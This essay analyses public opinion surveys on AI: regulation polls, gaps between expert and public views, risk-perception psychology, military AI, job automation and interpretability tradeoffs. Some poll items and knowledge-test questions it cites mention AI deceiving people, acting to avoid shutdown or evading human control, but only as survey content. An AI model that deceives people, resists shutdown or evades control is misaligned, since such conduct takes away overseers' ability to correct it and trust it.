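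The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full wording. Three questions paired up three approaches to regulation:

- **No regulation.** AI systems "would not be subject to regulatory requirements", and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- **Regulatory guardrails.** Companies would have to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control".
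- **Ban.** Building "AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence" would be illegal "for the time being", until more research had proved them safe.

Voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and guardrails to a ban by 66 to 21. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63 to 17.

The AI Policy Institute did not tell voters how capable AI is, but voters could infer something about this from the options. A rule to stop AI from evading human control suggests that AI might be able to do so, and a voter who had never considered this could pick up the belief from the question. The institute says that most of its policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, and several mentioned that rules might slow innovation. But the choice between guardrails and no regulation mentioned no drawback to guardrails, such as slower innovation. Even a voter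 who cares a great deal about innovation has little reason to refuse guardrails if they assume there is no drawback.

Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. It was highest when voters chose between guardrails and no regulation, and lowest on a question about government safety tests that included critics' warning that testing could "slow down American AI development". The questions describe different policies, so the warning can't explain the whole difference, but voters were less supportive when the question mentioned a drawback.

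Another question combined a belief and a policy in one statement. Voters read that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, and 84 percent agreed. A voter who thinks the risk is small but still wants Congress to look into it has no accurate way to answer. The 84 percent therefore can't be read as the share who believe the risk is serious, or as the share who would want action if they judged the risk for themselves.

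Comparisons in a question can also suggest how powerful AI is. When the institute asked about shared international safety standards "similar to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety", 49 percent of Republicans were in favour and 33 percent against. A month earlier, Fox News (2026) had asked registered voters whether to coordinate with other countries or act independently, and about six in ten Republicans chose to act independently. The two questions differ in several ways, but a voter who has just read about nuclear technology may well imagine a more dangerous AI.

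The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) divide voters' answers by characteristics such as gender, party, education and age. The institute did not ask voters what they think AI can do, when more powerful systems might arrive or how well they understand the technology. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 50 percent preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones, compared with 65 percent of all voters. Younger voters may think AI is more reliable, or they may worry less about the same risks, but the results don't show which.

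Some pollsters ask about the speed of progress. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 percent of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 8 percent thought it was developing more slowly than expected. This question measures surprise rather than beliefs about what AI can do. A person who expected almost nothing from AI and now sees it as a decent chatbot can give the same answer as a person who expected a good chatbot and now thinks AI can do a scientist's work.

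### A poll that tested what people know

The Future of Life Institute's poll from autumn 2025 went further by testing what the 2,000 adults surveyed knew about current AI, as well as describing the future systems and asking when they would arrive. The institute also has a clear position, and when it published the results it accused many leading AI companies of hampering efforts to create "any meaningful guardrails".

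The Future of Life Institute reports that 57 percent of respondents thought expert-level AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once it was proven safe and controllable, and 64 percent said the same of superhuman AI. Only 5 percent wanted companies to develop either technology as quickly as possible. About half expected expert-level AI within two years, and about half expected superhuman AI within five. The published results don't show whether respondents who expected these systems soon were more cautious than those who expected them later.

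Bryson Gillette compared respondents by their knowledge of AI. The pollsters listed 16 abilities and asked whether AI already had each one, would gain it later or never would. The high-knowledge group was the 24 percent who got at least 12 right, and the low-knowledge group was the 15 percent who got at most seven right. In the high group, 71 percent wanted expert-level AI either never or only after proof of safety, compared with 58 percent in the middle group and 45 percent in the low group.

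This 26-point difference is the best evidence in any of these surveys that beliefs about AI's abilities correlate with priorities, but it doesn't show that the beliefs cause the priorities. High scorers were older, with 47 percent aged 55 or over, and the AI Policy Institute found that concern about AI rises with age, from 41 percent of voters under 35 to 73 percent of those 65 and over. Older people may have been more cautious for reasons unrelated to what they know.

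The score also combines different kinds of belief. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can translate text, deceive people, and act to avoid being shut down. Fewer than half answered the question about deception correctly, and even fewer answered the one about shutdown correctly. A high score could therefore mean that someone thinks AI is capable, hard to control, or both. Results for each question would be more informative than the total.

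Self-rated knowledge showed the opposite pattern. People who said they had advanced or expert knowledge of AI and people who worked in AI were among the groups most supportive of unrestricted development, at 46 and 52 percent. A journalist could use the same poll to report that people who understand AI want more caution or that they want less, depending on whether "understand" means passing the pollsters' test or claiming expertise.

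High scorers were more likely than low scorers to consider curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI (91 percent versus 68 percent) and more likely to consider possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (79 percent versus 48 percent). They seem to expect both greater benefits and greater harms from AI, so it is hard to predict how a better-informed public would weigh the two.

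### What a majority for safety can support

A legislator who wants to know how voters currently feel about AI rules can take these results fairly seriously. Academics and campaigners used different questions and samples, and both found more support for safety than for speed, at least in the United States and Europe. In the institute's battleground polling, 81 percent of voters preferred guardrails to no regulation, close to the 78 percent in its national poll. The similar results make a fluke less likely, but they don't show whether people chose guardrails because they expect AI to be dangerous or because they would guard against even a small danger. A legislator therefore can't use the polls to predict how much of the majority would remain if AI became more reliable.

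Knowing that people hold one belief about AI isn't enough to tell what they value. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps those who think extinction is likely but didn't name AI don't care, as the title suggests. But they may also think that extinction is centuries away, or that no government could prevent it. A politician could use a workable plan to win over voters who think nothing can be done, but it would do little to persuade those who don't care.

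Pollsters can learn a bit more by offering conditional answers, as the Future of Life Institute did. In its poll, 57 percent of respondents objected to expert-level AI under current conditions. This included 40 percent who would allow it once it was proven safe and controllable, so their objection is, by their own account, performance-based. The other 17 percent said it should never be developed. Some of them may object on principle to machines that do the work of human experts, while others may believe that nobody could ever prove such a machine safe. A pollster could begin to separate these two groups by asking whether they would still object if scientists had proven it safe.

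## Surveys of what people believe about AI's abilities, risks and benefits

People disagree about what AI can do. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. About 22 percent agreed that generative AI, which produces text and images, can make the right decisions without human supervision, 53 percent disagreed, and the rest took neither side. Forty-nine percent agreed that generative AI can produce reliable content, while 26 percent disagreed. These respondents would presumably imagine different systems if asked to weigh safety against innovation.

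### Experts and the public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each participant saw a random 15 of 71 short statements about AI's future, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat", and rated how likely, risky and beneficial each development was, and how good or bad it was overall. The experts rated the developments as more likely, less risky, more beneficial and more positive overall than the public did. The two groups nearly agreed about medical diagnosis and criminal misuse, but not about AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions.

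The experts also seemed to weigh risks and benefits differently from the public. Brauner and colleagues estimated how strongly people's ratings of risk and benefit predicted their overall judgment, and risk counted for less, relative to benefit, among experts. If that is right, members of the public who adopted all of the experts' expectations might still like AI less than the experts do.

AI researchers and the public disagree more about AI's benefits than about its harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compared a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public. Among researchers, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the public. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent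 of the public. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, but the sample alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap.

Correcting the public's answers by substituting what experts believe is difficult because experts also disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent.

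Expert forecasts also change quickly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date AI researchers gave for an even chance of machines that can do every task better than people moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. Their answers also depend a good deal on how the question frames the forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes disagreement about how far AI will improve in specialised fields by 2030, and when. Because experts disagree, a pollster who wanted to replace Maria's beliefs about AI with an expert's would have to decide which expert to use.

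### Expecting a good AI doctor without wanting one

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked people about AI's ability to do the work of doctors and teachers, and about their preference for having AI do it. The 815 participants were Americans without a background in computer science, most of them under 40. In the questions about doctors, they said whether AI would be at least as good as human doctors at managing medical treatment in 10 to 20 years, and whether they would then prefer AI to manage their own treatment.

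Leaving aside people who were unsure, between 35 and 40 percent of respondents expected AI to match or beat doctors, but only about one in ten wanted AI to manage their treatment. So about a quarter expected AI to be at least as good as a doctor but did not say they wanted it.

This looks like an objection on principle, but the wording allows other explanations. A patient who expects AI to be as good as a doctor loses nothing medically by choosing the doctor, so even a slight preference for human company would be enough to decide the choice. That patient might switch if the AI were twice as good. Another patient might think that AI will choose treatments well but won't notice when someone is too frightened to ask a question, which is also a belief about AI's abilities.

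Eom and colleagues tried to measure principled opposition more directly. In their survey, 26.5 percent agreed that "regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence". Taken literally, this means that better performance would not change their minds. But slightly fewer respondents, 24 percent, agreed that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong at all, so at least a few people called AI wrong without seeing it as a moral question. Some of them may have been expressing dislike of AI, which doesn't show whether better systems would win them over.

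### What a risk rating measures

Many surveys of this kind borrow from the *psychometric method*, which psychologists including Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers ask people to rate a range of hazards on numerical scales, such as how risky, familiar, controllable or dreadful each one is, and then look for the qualities that go with a high rating for risk. People tend to see more risk in hazards that are new, frightening and hard to control. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) note in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* that AI is a typical case, since it is new and seems hard to control, whereas traffic is familiar.

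In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that experts' ratings of risk followed the expected number of deaths fairly closely, while the public's ratings also reflected qualities such as how much people dread a hazard. Two people can therefore agree on how many deaths a technology will cause and still rate its risk differently.

A risk rating combines a belief about AI with a value weight, so it doesn't measure capability beliefs alone. Cleo, who minds errors more than Ana does, and Ben, who expects more of them, could both give the AI assistant a higher risk rating than Ana would. A researcher who uses the rating to explain opposition has not separated the effect of beliefs from the effect of values.

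Ratings of likelihood come closer to measuring belief alone. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also by Brauner's team, surveyed 1,100 people in Germany, who rated the same kind of statements about AI in ten years' time. On scales where zero is neutral, respondents rated criminal misuse of AI +68 for likelihood and −66 for overall value. They thought it fairly likely that humans would lose control of AI (+18) and fairly unlikely that AI would decide about people's deaths (−33), and they disliked both prospects.

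In *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (2025), Dolan reports that a development's perceived likelihood was almost unrelated to its perceived risk or benefit. Ratings of risk and benefit together explained over 96 percent of the variation in how good or bad people found the developments, and perceived likelihood was not a significant predictor.

Beliefs about AI's future may affect what people want more than it appears from these results. Participants judged how good or bad each development would be, and a disaster is just as bad if it is unlikely. But its likelihood matters when people choose priorities. Someone who thinks AI will never escape human control can find the idea horrifying and still see no reason to delay a cancer treatment to prevent it. The 96 percent figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because a person who has just called something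 very useful and not at all risky has almost said that it is good.

### Why risk and benefit move in opposite directions

People who see a technology as more useful also tend to see it as safer. Alhakami and Slovic described this pattern in 1994, and Brauner and colleagues report that it has appeared in research on topics from nuclear energy to genetically modified food. The pattern is odd because a powerful technology can easily be both very useful and very dangerous.

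Psychologists often explain the pattern by the *affect heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people judge something by their general good or bad feeling about it. If they like nuclear power, they conclude that it is useful and safe. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this by putting people under time pressure, so that they would rely more on their feelings, and the link between low perceived risk and high perceived benefit became stronger. They also gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. People who read that the benefits were great tended to judge the risks to be lower, although the text had not mentioned risks.

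If people use the same shortcut to judge AI, many of their stated beliefs about its capabilities may only be expressions of feeling. Someone who says AI makes too many mistakes might be expressing dislike of it, and would still dislike it after seeing excellent test results.

There is some evidence of this pattern for AI. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses and treatments of AI, from thanking a chatbot to letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Each participant saw 12 of them and ticked any of five qualities that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each one was from 1 to 7. Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was rated least acceptable, at 1.31. Of the people who judged it, 94 percent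 called it risky and 8 percent saw a benefit.

Across all 100 items, the share of people who ticked "risky" correlated at −0.43 with the share who ticked "beneficial". The link is clear, but differences in perceived risk account for only about 18 percent of the differences in perceived benefit. Perceived benefit correlated more strongly with how unnatural an item seemed (−0.62). A general feeling could explain why people apparently see little use in things that strike them as unnatural.

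But a sensible belief about what an AI system can do can also produce a negative correlation between ratings of risk and benefit. Consider a system that looks for tumours in scans. Someone who thinks it is nearly always right will expect it to save many lives and harm few patients, while someone who thinks it is often wrong will expect the opposite. Because accuracy affects both risk and benefit, their ratings will differ in this way even if neither person has any feelings about AI. For systems like this, the correlation can't show whether a survey has measured feelings about AI or beliefs about its capability.

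Finucane's one-sided texts are better evidence, since they changed perceived risk without mentioning risk. But readers who learned that a technology was very beneficial may have reasonably guessed that engineers had made it work well, which the text never stated, and inferred from this background belief that it was safe.

### Beliefs that come from values

Values may also shape beliefs, as Kahan and others argue in their work on cultural cognition. In 2009, Kahan and his colleagues published an experiment on nanotechnology, which few Americans knew much about. People with opposing worldviews judged it similarly when they had no information. After reading the same balanced facts, those who valued hierarchy and free enterprise became more likely to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, and those who valued equality and solidarity became less likely to. If people respond to information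 about AI in the same way, giving all survey respondents the same facts won't lead them to the same beliefs.

Worries about AI seem to be part of a broader concern about risk. Rafe and colleagues analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 Americans and sorted respondents into four groups by how they saw AI's risks. The most worried group, 29 percent of respondents, also tended to see speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as bigger problems in their own communities. Speeding has little to do with AI, so respondents' answers about AI probably reflect their general attitudes and not only what they know about the technology.

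Rafe and colleagues interpret this as support for the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1982 that people judge many different hazards through a shared worldview. That interpretation may be right, but other traits could also link concern about AI to concern about bad driving. Some people worry more than others about nearly everything, and some choose the serious end of any scale.

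Other researchers question whether people hold these values before they are surveyed. According to the theory of *constructed preferences*, people often work out what they want while answering, so the method of asking affects the result. The classic evidence comes from gambling experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic in the early 1970s. Many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet, so their two answers did not come from a single ranking of the bets.

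Questions about AI seem at least as likely to catch people unprepared. Few parents have considered how much of their child's privacy they would give up for a better AI tutor. If a parent makes up an answer on the spot, even a more careful survey may record a value weight that the parent didn't hold before the survey and won't hold for long after it.

### Why beliefs and values are still worth separating

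Researchers can separate what a person believes about AI from what he dislikes about it, even if the dislike causes the belief. Suppose Ben expects 20 added errors because he dislikes unsupervised machines. Whatever its cause, that expectation gives him a reason to refuse, and he would have less reason if he came to expect five. His dislike may make him harder to convince, but researchers can measure this in experiments that try to shift beliefs.

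People can also generally distinguish what they expect AI to do from what they want it to do. The Germans in Brauner's survey thought criminal misuse of AI very likely, even though they rated it the worst of all the developments they were asked about. These results are averages, so some individuals may still have been wishful thinkers.

Eriksson and colleagues tested this more directly. For each use of AI, they compared how people who found it acceptable and people who found it unacceptable described it. The two groups largely agreed about which uses were riskier than others (a correlation of 0.69), but barely agreed about which were more beneficial (0.20). If the descriptions only reflected approval or disapproval, the groups should have had little in common on either measure. People's views of risk therefore seem to depend a good deal on the particular use, while their views of benefit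 may be closer to general approval or disapproval.

The researchers then repeated their main analysis with descriptions that gave both camps equal weight, so that a use could not look risky simply because most people disapproved of it. The five qualities then predicted 46.6 percent of the variation in acceptability, down from 91.4 percent in the original analysis.

Much of the original figure therefore probably came from people keeping their own answers consistent. But the balanced figure may be too low. Only about 70 people judged each use, and hardly any of them can have approved of AI launching nuclear weapons, so the supporters' description of that use must rest on very few people. The true figure may well lie between the two, in which case people's beliefs about each use would still play a substantial role.

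The objection that people construct their preferences as they answer is harder to address. Eriksson's team could predict people's judgments of uses left out of its analysis, so respondents were not answering at random. But invented preferences can also be predictable, as the gamblers' were. Before claiming that someone cares about an error four times as much as a minute, a researcher should check that a differently worded question gives roughly the same ratio. If it doesn't, there may be no stable weight to find, and the researcher should report a range.

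### Who supports military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines how strongly general views of AI, moral principles and attitudes to war each predict support for military uses of AI. It reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five members of the European Union. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses were, three of them lethal. The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

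That last use was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom. People preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones, and among the lethal uses they preferred those that left more of the decision to a human.

Seeing AI as beneficial to society was the best predictor of support for military AI. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived benefits, support was 0.45 points higher, with the other predictors held constant. Respondents who were more willing to use military force were also more supportive (0.17 per point). Principled opposition to lethal autonomy, such as the belief that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, made practically no difference to overall support (−0.01).

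People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use (0.10 per point), although the researchers had expected the opposite. The risks included mass unemployment, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence.

The belief that AI is powerful fits this pattern better than a general liking or disliking of AI. Liking or disliking can't explain it on its own, because people who dislike AI should see more risks and support it less. Someone who believes AI is powerful may expect it to boost the economy, threaten humanity and win battles. People who scored highest on the Future of Life Institute's knowledge test also saw more benefits and more dangers in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite similar results from a survey by Bao and others, in which 41 percent of scientists perceived both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the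 public.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that respondents who fear AI may want their own army to have it before a rival does. They also suggest that a high risk rating may just mean that a person considers AI important. The researchers say that a survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations. Another possibility is that some respondents agree strongly with whatever they read, which would raise their scores for benefits, risks and support alike.

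The role of perceived benefits is also less clear than it seems from the large number. None of the four questions about benefits concerned how well AI works in war. One was about whether AI would help political parties communicate with voters, which has no obvious bearing on whether an army should use it to pick targets. The measure of perceived benefits may therefore reflect beliefs about AI's capability, a general fondness for AI, or both. Eriksson found that supporters and opponents hardly agree about benefits, which is a reason to suspect that fondness plays a large part.

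On a common scale for comparing predictors, principled opposition had an effect of −0.17 on support for the fully autonomous lethal system, about eight times as large as its effect on support for military AI in general. Perceived benefits still had a larger effect (0.74). A pollster who asked about "military AI" as a whole could easily miss the principled objection, because it applies mainly to this one use.

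Even this objection may rest on beliefs about AI's abilities as well as on principle. A person can agree that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control because they find it degrading to be killed by a machine, or because they assume the machine will kill the wrong people. Jungherr and colleagues did not ask how accurate respondents thought the weapons would be. Experiments that tell respondents how accurate autonomous weapons are can test the second reason directly.

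### What changed after ChatGPT

People's answers may change over time even if their values do not. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, ran the same survey in Switzerland before and after the release of ChatGPT, in January and February 2022 and in July and August 2023, with about 1,500 people each time. Respondents judged whether AI should make seven kinds of decision, including setting insurance premiums, diagnosing patients, selecting job applicants and releasing prisoners.

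Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of people who found it "not acceptable at all" for AI to decide rose from 23.9 to 30.1 percent. The share who wanted only humans involved, without even advice from AI, rose from 18.0 to 25.5 percent. Acceptance fell among people with less education but stayed fairly stable among university graduates.

In both surveys, the researchers tried to give all respondents the same idea of AI. They described it as software that learns from data, gave examples such as self-driving cars and face recognition, and excluded "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence". But the description did not mention how often such software makes mistakes, and respondents may have understood the same words differently in the second survey. By then, 96 percent had heard of ChatGPT and 45 percent had tried it. Someone who pictured a bank's credit-scoring program in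 2022 may have pictured a chatbot in 2023, and chatbots that make up facts are poorly suited to deciding whether to release a prisoner.

Baumann and colleagues think news about such failures probably contributed to the decline. This is plausible, because the Swiss had learned a lot about AI in 17 months and nothing obvious had happened to make them care more about wrongly refused loans. The difference between graduates and others could also reflect beliefs, if the two groups had read different news or used AI for different things.

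The growing demand for human-only decisions looks more like a change in values, because people who refuse even advice from AI seem to object to more than its errors. But bad advice can mislead a doctor, so people who had lost confidence in AI's accuracy might refuse it too. Many respondents may also have had no settled view in 2022. Before ChatGPT, the idea of a machine deciding on someone's release from prison may have seemed far-fetched, and people who answered casually then may have thought about it seriously the second time.

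The researchers acknowledge that they cannot identify the causes from their data. They could have learned more by asking in both surveys how many wrong decisions respondents expected from AI, and from a human, in every 100 cases. They could then have compared people who expected the same number of errors in 2022 and 2023. If acceptance had fallen just as much among them, a loss of confidence in AI's accuracy could not have been the main reason. If it had barely fallen, better systems might have restored much of the lost acceptance.

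## Experiments that state how well the AI performs

Some researchers tell respondents how well an AI system works before asking whether they want it. Objections based on performance presumably disappear when respondents are told the system works well, leaving only those based on principle.

The results of these experiments depend on whether they describe an AI that is as good as a human, slightly better, or both better and cheaper. For example, Dina thinks a person should answer for whatever her company does. She would refuse an AI assistant that made no more errors than a person and saved one minute per task, but she would accept it if it saved two. The company would then classify her objection as being about performance, even though she would still think a person should answer for what it does.

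### Jobs for a better and cheaper AI

*Performance or Principle*, an October 2025 working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard, varied the stated capability of AI in a survey about American jobs. Each of the 2,357 participants rated ten occupations picked at random from a list of 940. As Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) explain in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, participants first said whether AI should assist the workers or fully automate their core tasks, "given current capabilities". They then answered again for an imagined AI that could "outperform humans in core tasks in this job" at a much lower cost.

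For 30 percent of occupations, a majority of respondents supported automation with current AI. That share rose to 58 percent when they were asked about a better AI. In *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute tells business leaders that much of the public's hesitation is about performance, and that acceptance will grow as their models improve. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports 94 percent support for current AI that only assists workers, and nearly 96 percent when the AI is better.

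The 30 and 58 percent are shares of occupations, not of people. An occupation changes category when support among its raters passes 50 percent. If support for automating travel agents rose from 45 to 55 percent, the occupation would change category, although only one rater in ten might have changed their mind. The rise from 30 to 58 percent could therefore reflect large or small changes of opinion. The survey also produced only about 25 ratings per occupation (23,570 in total), so one or two people decided the result in close cases.

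To check whether the remaining opposition was principled, Friis and Riley also measured *moral repugnance*, the view that using AI for a job is inherently wrong however well it performs. Participants answered seven items on a scale from 1 to 7. One item stated that machines should never do the job, even if AI became far more advanced, and another asked whether participants would feel betrayed to find AI doing it. The researchers averaged the answers for each occupation and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance differences between raters. They classed the use of AI in an occupation as repugnant if the whole interval lay above the midpoint of 4, permissible if it all lay below 4, and ambivalent otherwise.

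The scores in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) include 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists, and 2.17 for file clerks. About 12 percent of occupations counted as repugnant.

That 12 percent depends partly on the size of the survey. With about 25 raters per occupation, the intervals are wide, so an occupation with an average of 4.4 would probably count as ambivalent. With 500 raters, the same average would probably count as repugnant. A larger survey would probably find more occupations that people want to keep human, and more that they would happily hand over to AI.

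Even with better and cheaper AI, automating about 42 percent of occupations lacked majority support. Only 12 percent were repugnant to automate, so at least 30 percent lacked majority support without being repugnant. The occupations without majority support included nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers. Someone may not want an AI to run a reactor, even if it outperforms humans on an ordinary day, because they worry about a single catastrophic mistake, which is still a worry about performance.

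Objections to replacing bakers are harder to classify. Some respondents may have wanted bakers to keep their jobs. That objection is about consequences, but it gets stronger as AI improves, because a machine that bakes badly wouldn't replace bakers. Describing the AI as superb and cheap could therefore remove some people's objections and give others a new one. Riley warns that people may be less comfortable once automation starts, and the survey did not ask participants about their own occupations.

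People may also accept AI for some tasks within an occupation but not others. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they use generative AI for, and found they often accepted it for one task but not for a similar one. One academic used it to get the key points for a lecture but would not let it write the whole thing, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Friis and Riley asked survey participants for a single answer about automating the clergy's core tasks, even if they would let AI write the parish newsletter but not hear confession.

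### Cost, consistency and the wish to please

Friis and Riley raised the AI's stated performance and lowered its stated cost in the same sentence, so a participant who changed their mind about automated accountants may have done so for either reason. The researchers could have separated the two reasons by giving different participants different descriptions of the AI, covering all four combinations of performance (as good as a human or better) and cost (the same as a human or lower).

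The first rating also didn't specify how capable the AI was, so someone who thinks AI already outperforms accountants has no new reason to support automating their work in the second. The increase in support therefore depends partly on how far below human level participants think today's AI is. If the same participants repeated the survey after a year of impressive progress, the increase might shrink, even if their values and their answers about the better AI stayed the same.

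Asking each participant almost the same question twice may also have biased the results. Some may have repeated their first answer to appear consistent, which would make performance seem less important than it is. Others may have guessed that the researchers expected a better AI to win more support, and answered accordingly. This *demand effect* would make performance seem more important than it is.

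*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, participants chose between news articles from different outlets. Some first read that the researchers expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, and others read the opposite prediction. Neither group's choices shifted toward the prediction it had read. Even an offer of 25 cents for confirming the hypothesis had no detectable effect on average, although it made a difference in some experiments.

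These results are encouraging for survey experiments in general, but less so for Friis and Riley's. Most of Mummolo and Peterson's participants saw only one version of a scenario, and many never grasped what the researchers were testing. Without any hints, a third of participants picked the right hypothesis from a list. Telling them the hypothesis raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points in the first two surveys. Friis and Riley's participants saw the AI improve from one question to the next, so they hardly needed to be told what the experiment was testing. Mummolo and Peterson cite the same worry about designs in which one person completes a series of related tasks.

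Researchers could largely settle the matter by asking half the participants only about current AI and the other half only about the better AI. Participants would then have no earlier answer to stick to, and few would see what the researchers were comparing.

### Giving up explanations for accuracy

Shortly before the release of ChatGPT, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 participants on whether people want AI systems to be *interpretable*, meaning that a person can understand how a system reaches its decisions (*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). In the first study, participants rated how important it was for 20 kinds of AI to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 out of 5 overall, 5 for an AI that reviews parole cases and 2 for one that organises pictures.

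In a later study, the researchers stated how accurate the AI was. They asked 261 Americans about AI that allocates vaccines, sends first responders after a hurricane, reviews insurance claims, makes hiring decisions or gives seats to standby passengers. For each use, participants rated how important explanations were for four models, which were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time. The researchers stopped at 90 percent partly because few models at the time did better.

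Participants seemed to find explanations slightly less important for the more accurate models, but the average rating never fell below 3.72 out of 5. If people wanted explanations only to catch mistakes, they should have cared much less about them when the AI was wrong 10 times out of 100 instead of 40. The small drop suggests that people value explanations for other reasons too, or that they paid little attention to the stated accuracy.

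None of these ratings required participants to give anything up. Nussberger and colleagues then showed people a slider with a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI at one end and a "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate" one at the other. Participants leaned toward accuracy on average, both in a study of 112 people and in one of 1,344. Judging from the published figures, though, the average position was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point, so many people probably leaned toward explainability.

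When participants rated explanations alone, they rated them as more important if the stakes were high. When they had to choose between explanations and accuracy, high stakes pushed them further toward accuracy, though this effect was very small in the larger study. Nussberger and colleagues call people's attitudes to interpretability "capricious", which seems unfair, because a patient can want an explanation from every AI doctor, however accurate, and still give it up to avoid a wrong diagnosis. In the formula for adding up values and beliefs, explanations would have a positive weight and accuracy a larger one. If the patient's life is at risk, both weights may rise, and accuracy's may rise more.

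The slider probably also exaggerated the preference for accuracy. A completely inaccurate AI is useless however well it explains itself, so people had little reason to choose that end. The researchers acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it sound more valuable. A hospital is more likely to face a choice such as 95 percent accuracy without explanations or 92 percent with them, and the slider can't show which of those people would choose.

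Members of two citizens' juries in the UK had more time to think about the same tradeoff. Each jury had 18 members of the public, who met for five days. They considered three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability, and voted for one in each of four scenarios, two of which involved healthcare. The results, published in 2021, showed that jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in the other two scenarios.

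The jurors thought explanations would help people learn how to improve their prospects and help humans find and correct biases in the system. Participants who move a slider after reading a short description may not think of either benefit. Correcting biases is also partly about performance, since a juror who chooses a less accurate system because its biases can be corrected may expect it to make better decisions in the long run. Thirty-six people who discussed a question together for days can't represent the whole country, but their votes are a reason not to assume that the public always puts accuracy first.

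### Autonomous weapons and the public conscience

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human input. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty to ban them, has argued that they may conflict with the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this claim in a 2013 survey and found that about 55 percent of Americans opposed such weapons. She did not describe how well the weapons would work.

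Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, repeated a version of her question in 2016. Some of his respondents also read that the weapons would protect American troops or would be more effective than the alternatives. Among respondents who did not read this, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons and 38 percent supported them. Those who did read it were more supportive. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

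Carpenter objected in *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that Horowitz had asked leading questions and described only advantages. If he had told people that the weapons might malfunction or slaughter civilians, he would presumably have found more opposition. She also thought that his scenarios measured the wrong thing. If a pollster tells people that torture works and will stop a bomb, some of them will support it, but this doesn't show that their conscience approves of torture. Carpenter preferred to ask a plain question and let people explain their answers in their own words. In her survey, opponents tended to cite moral principles, and most supporters wanted to protect their own country's forces.

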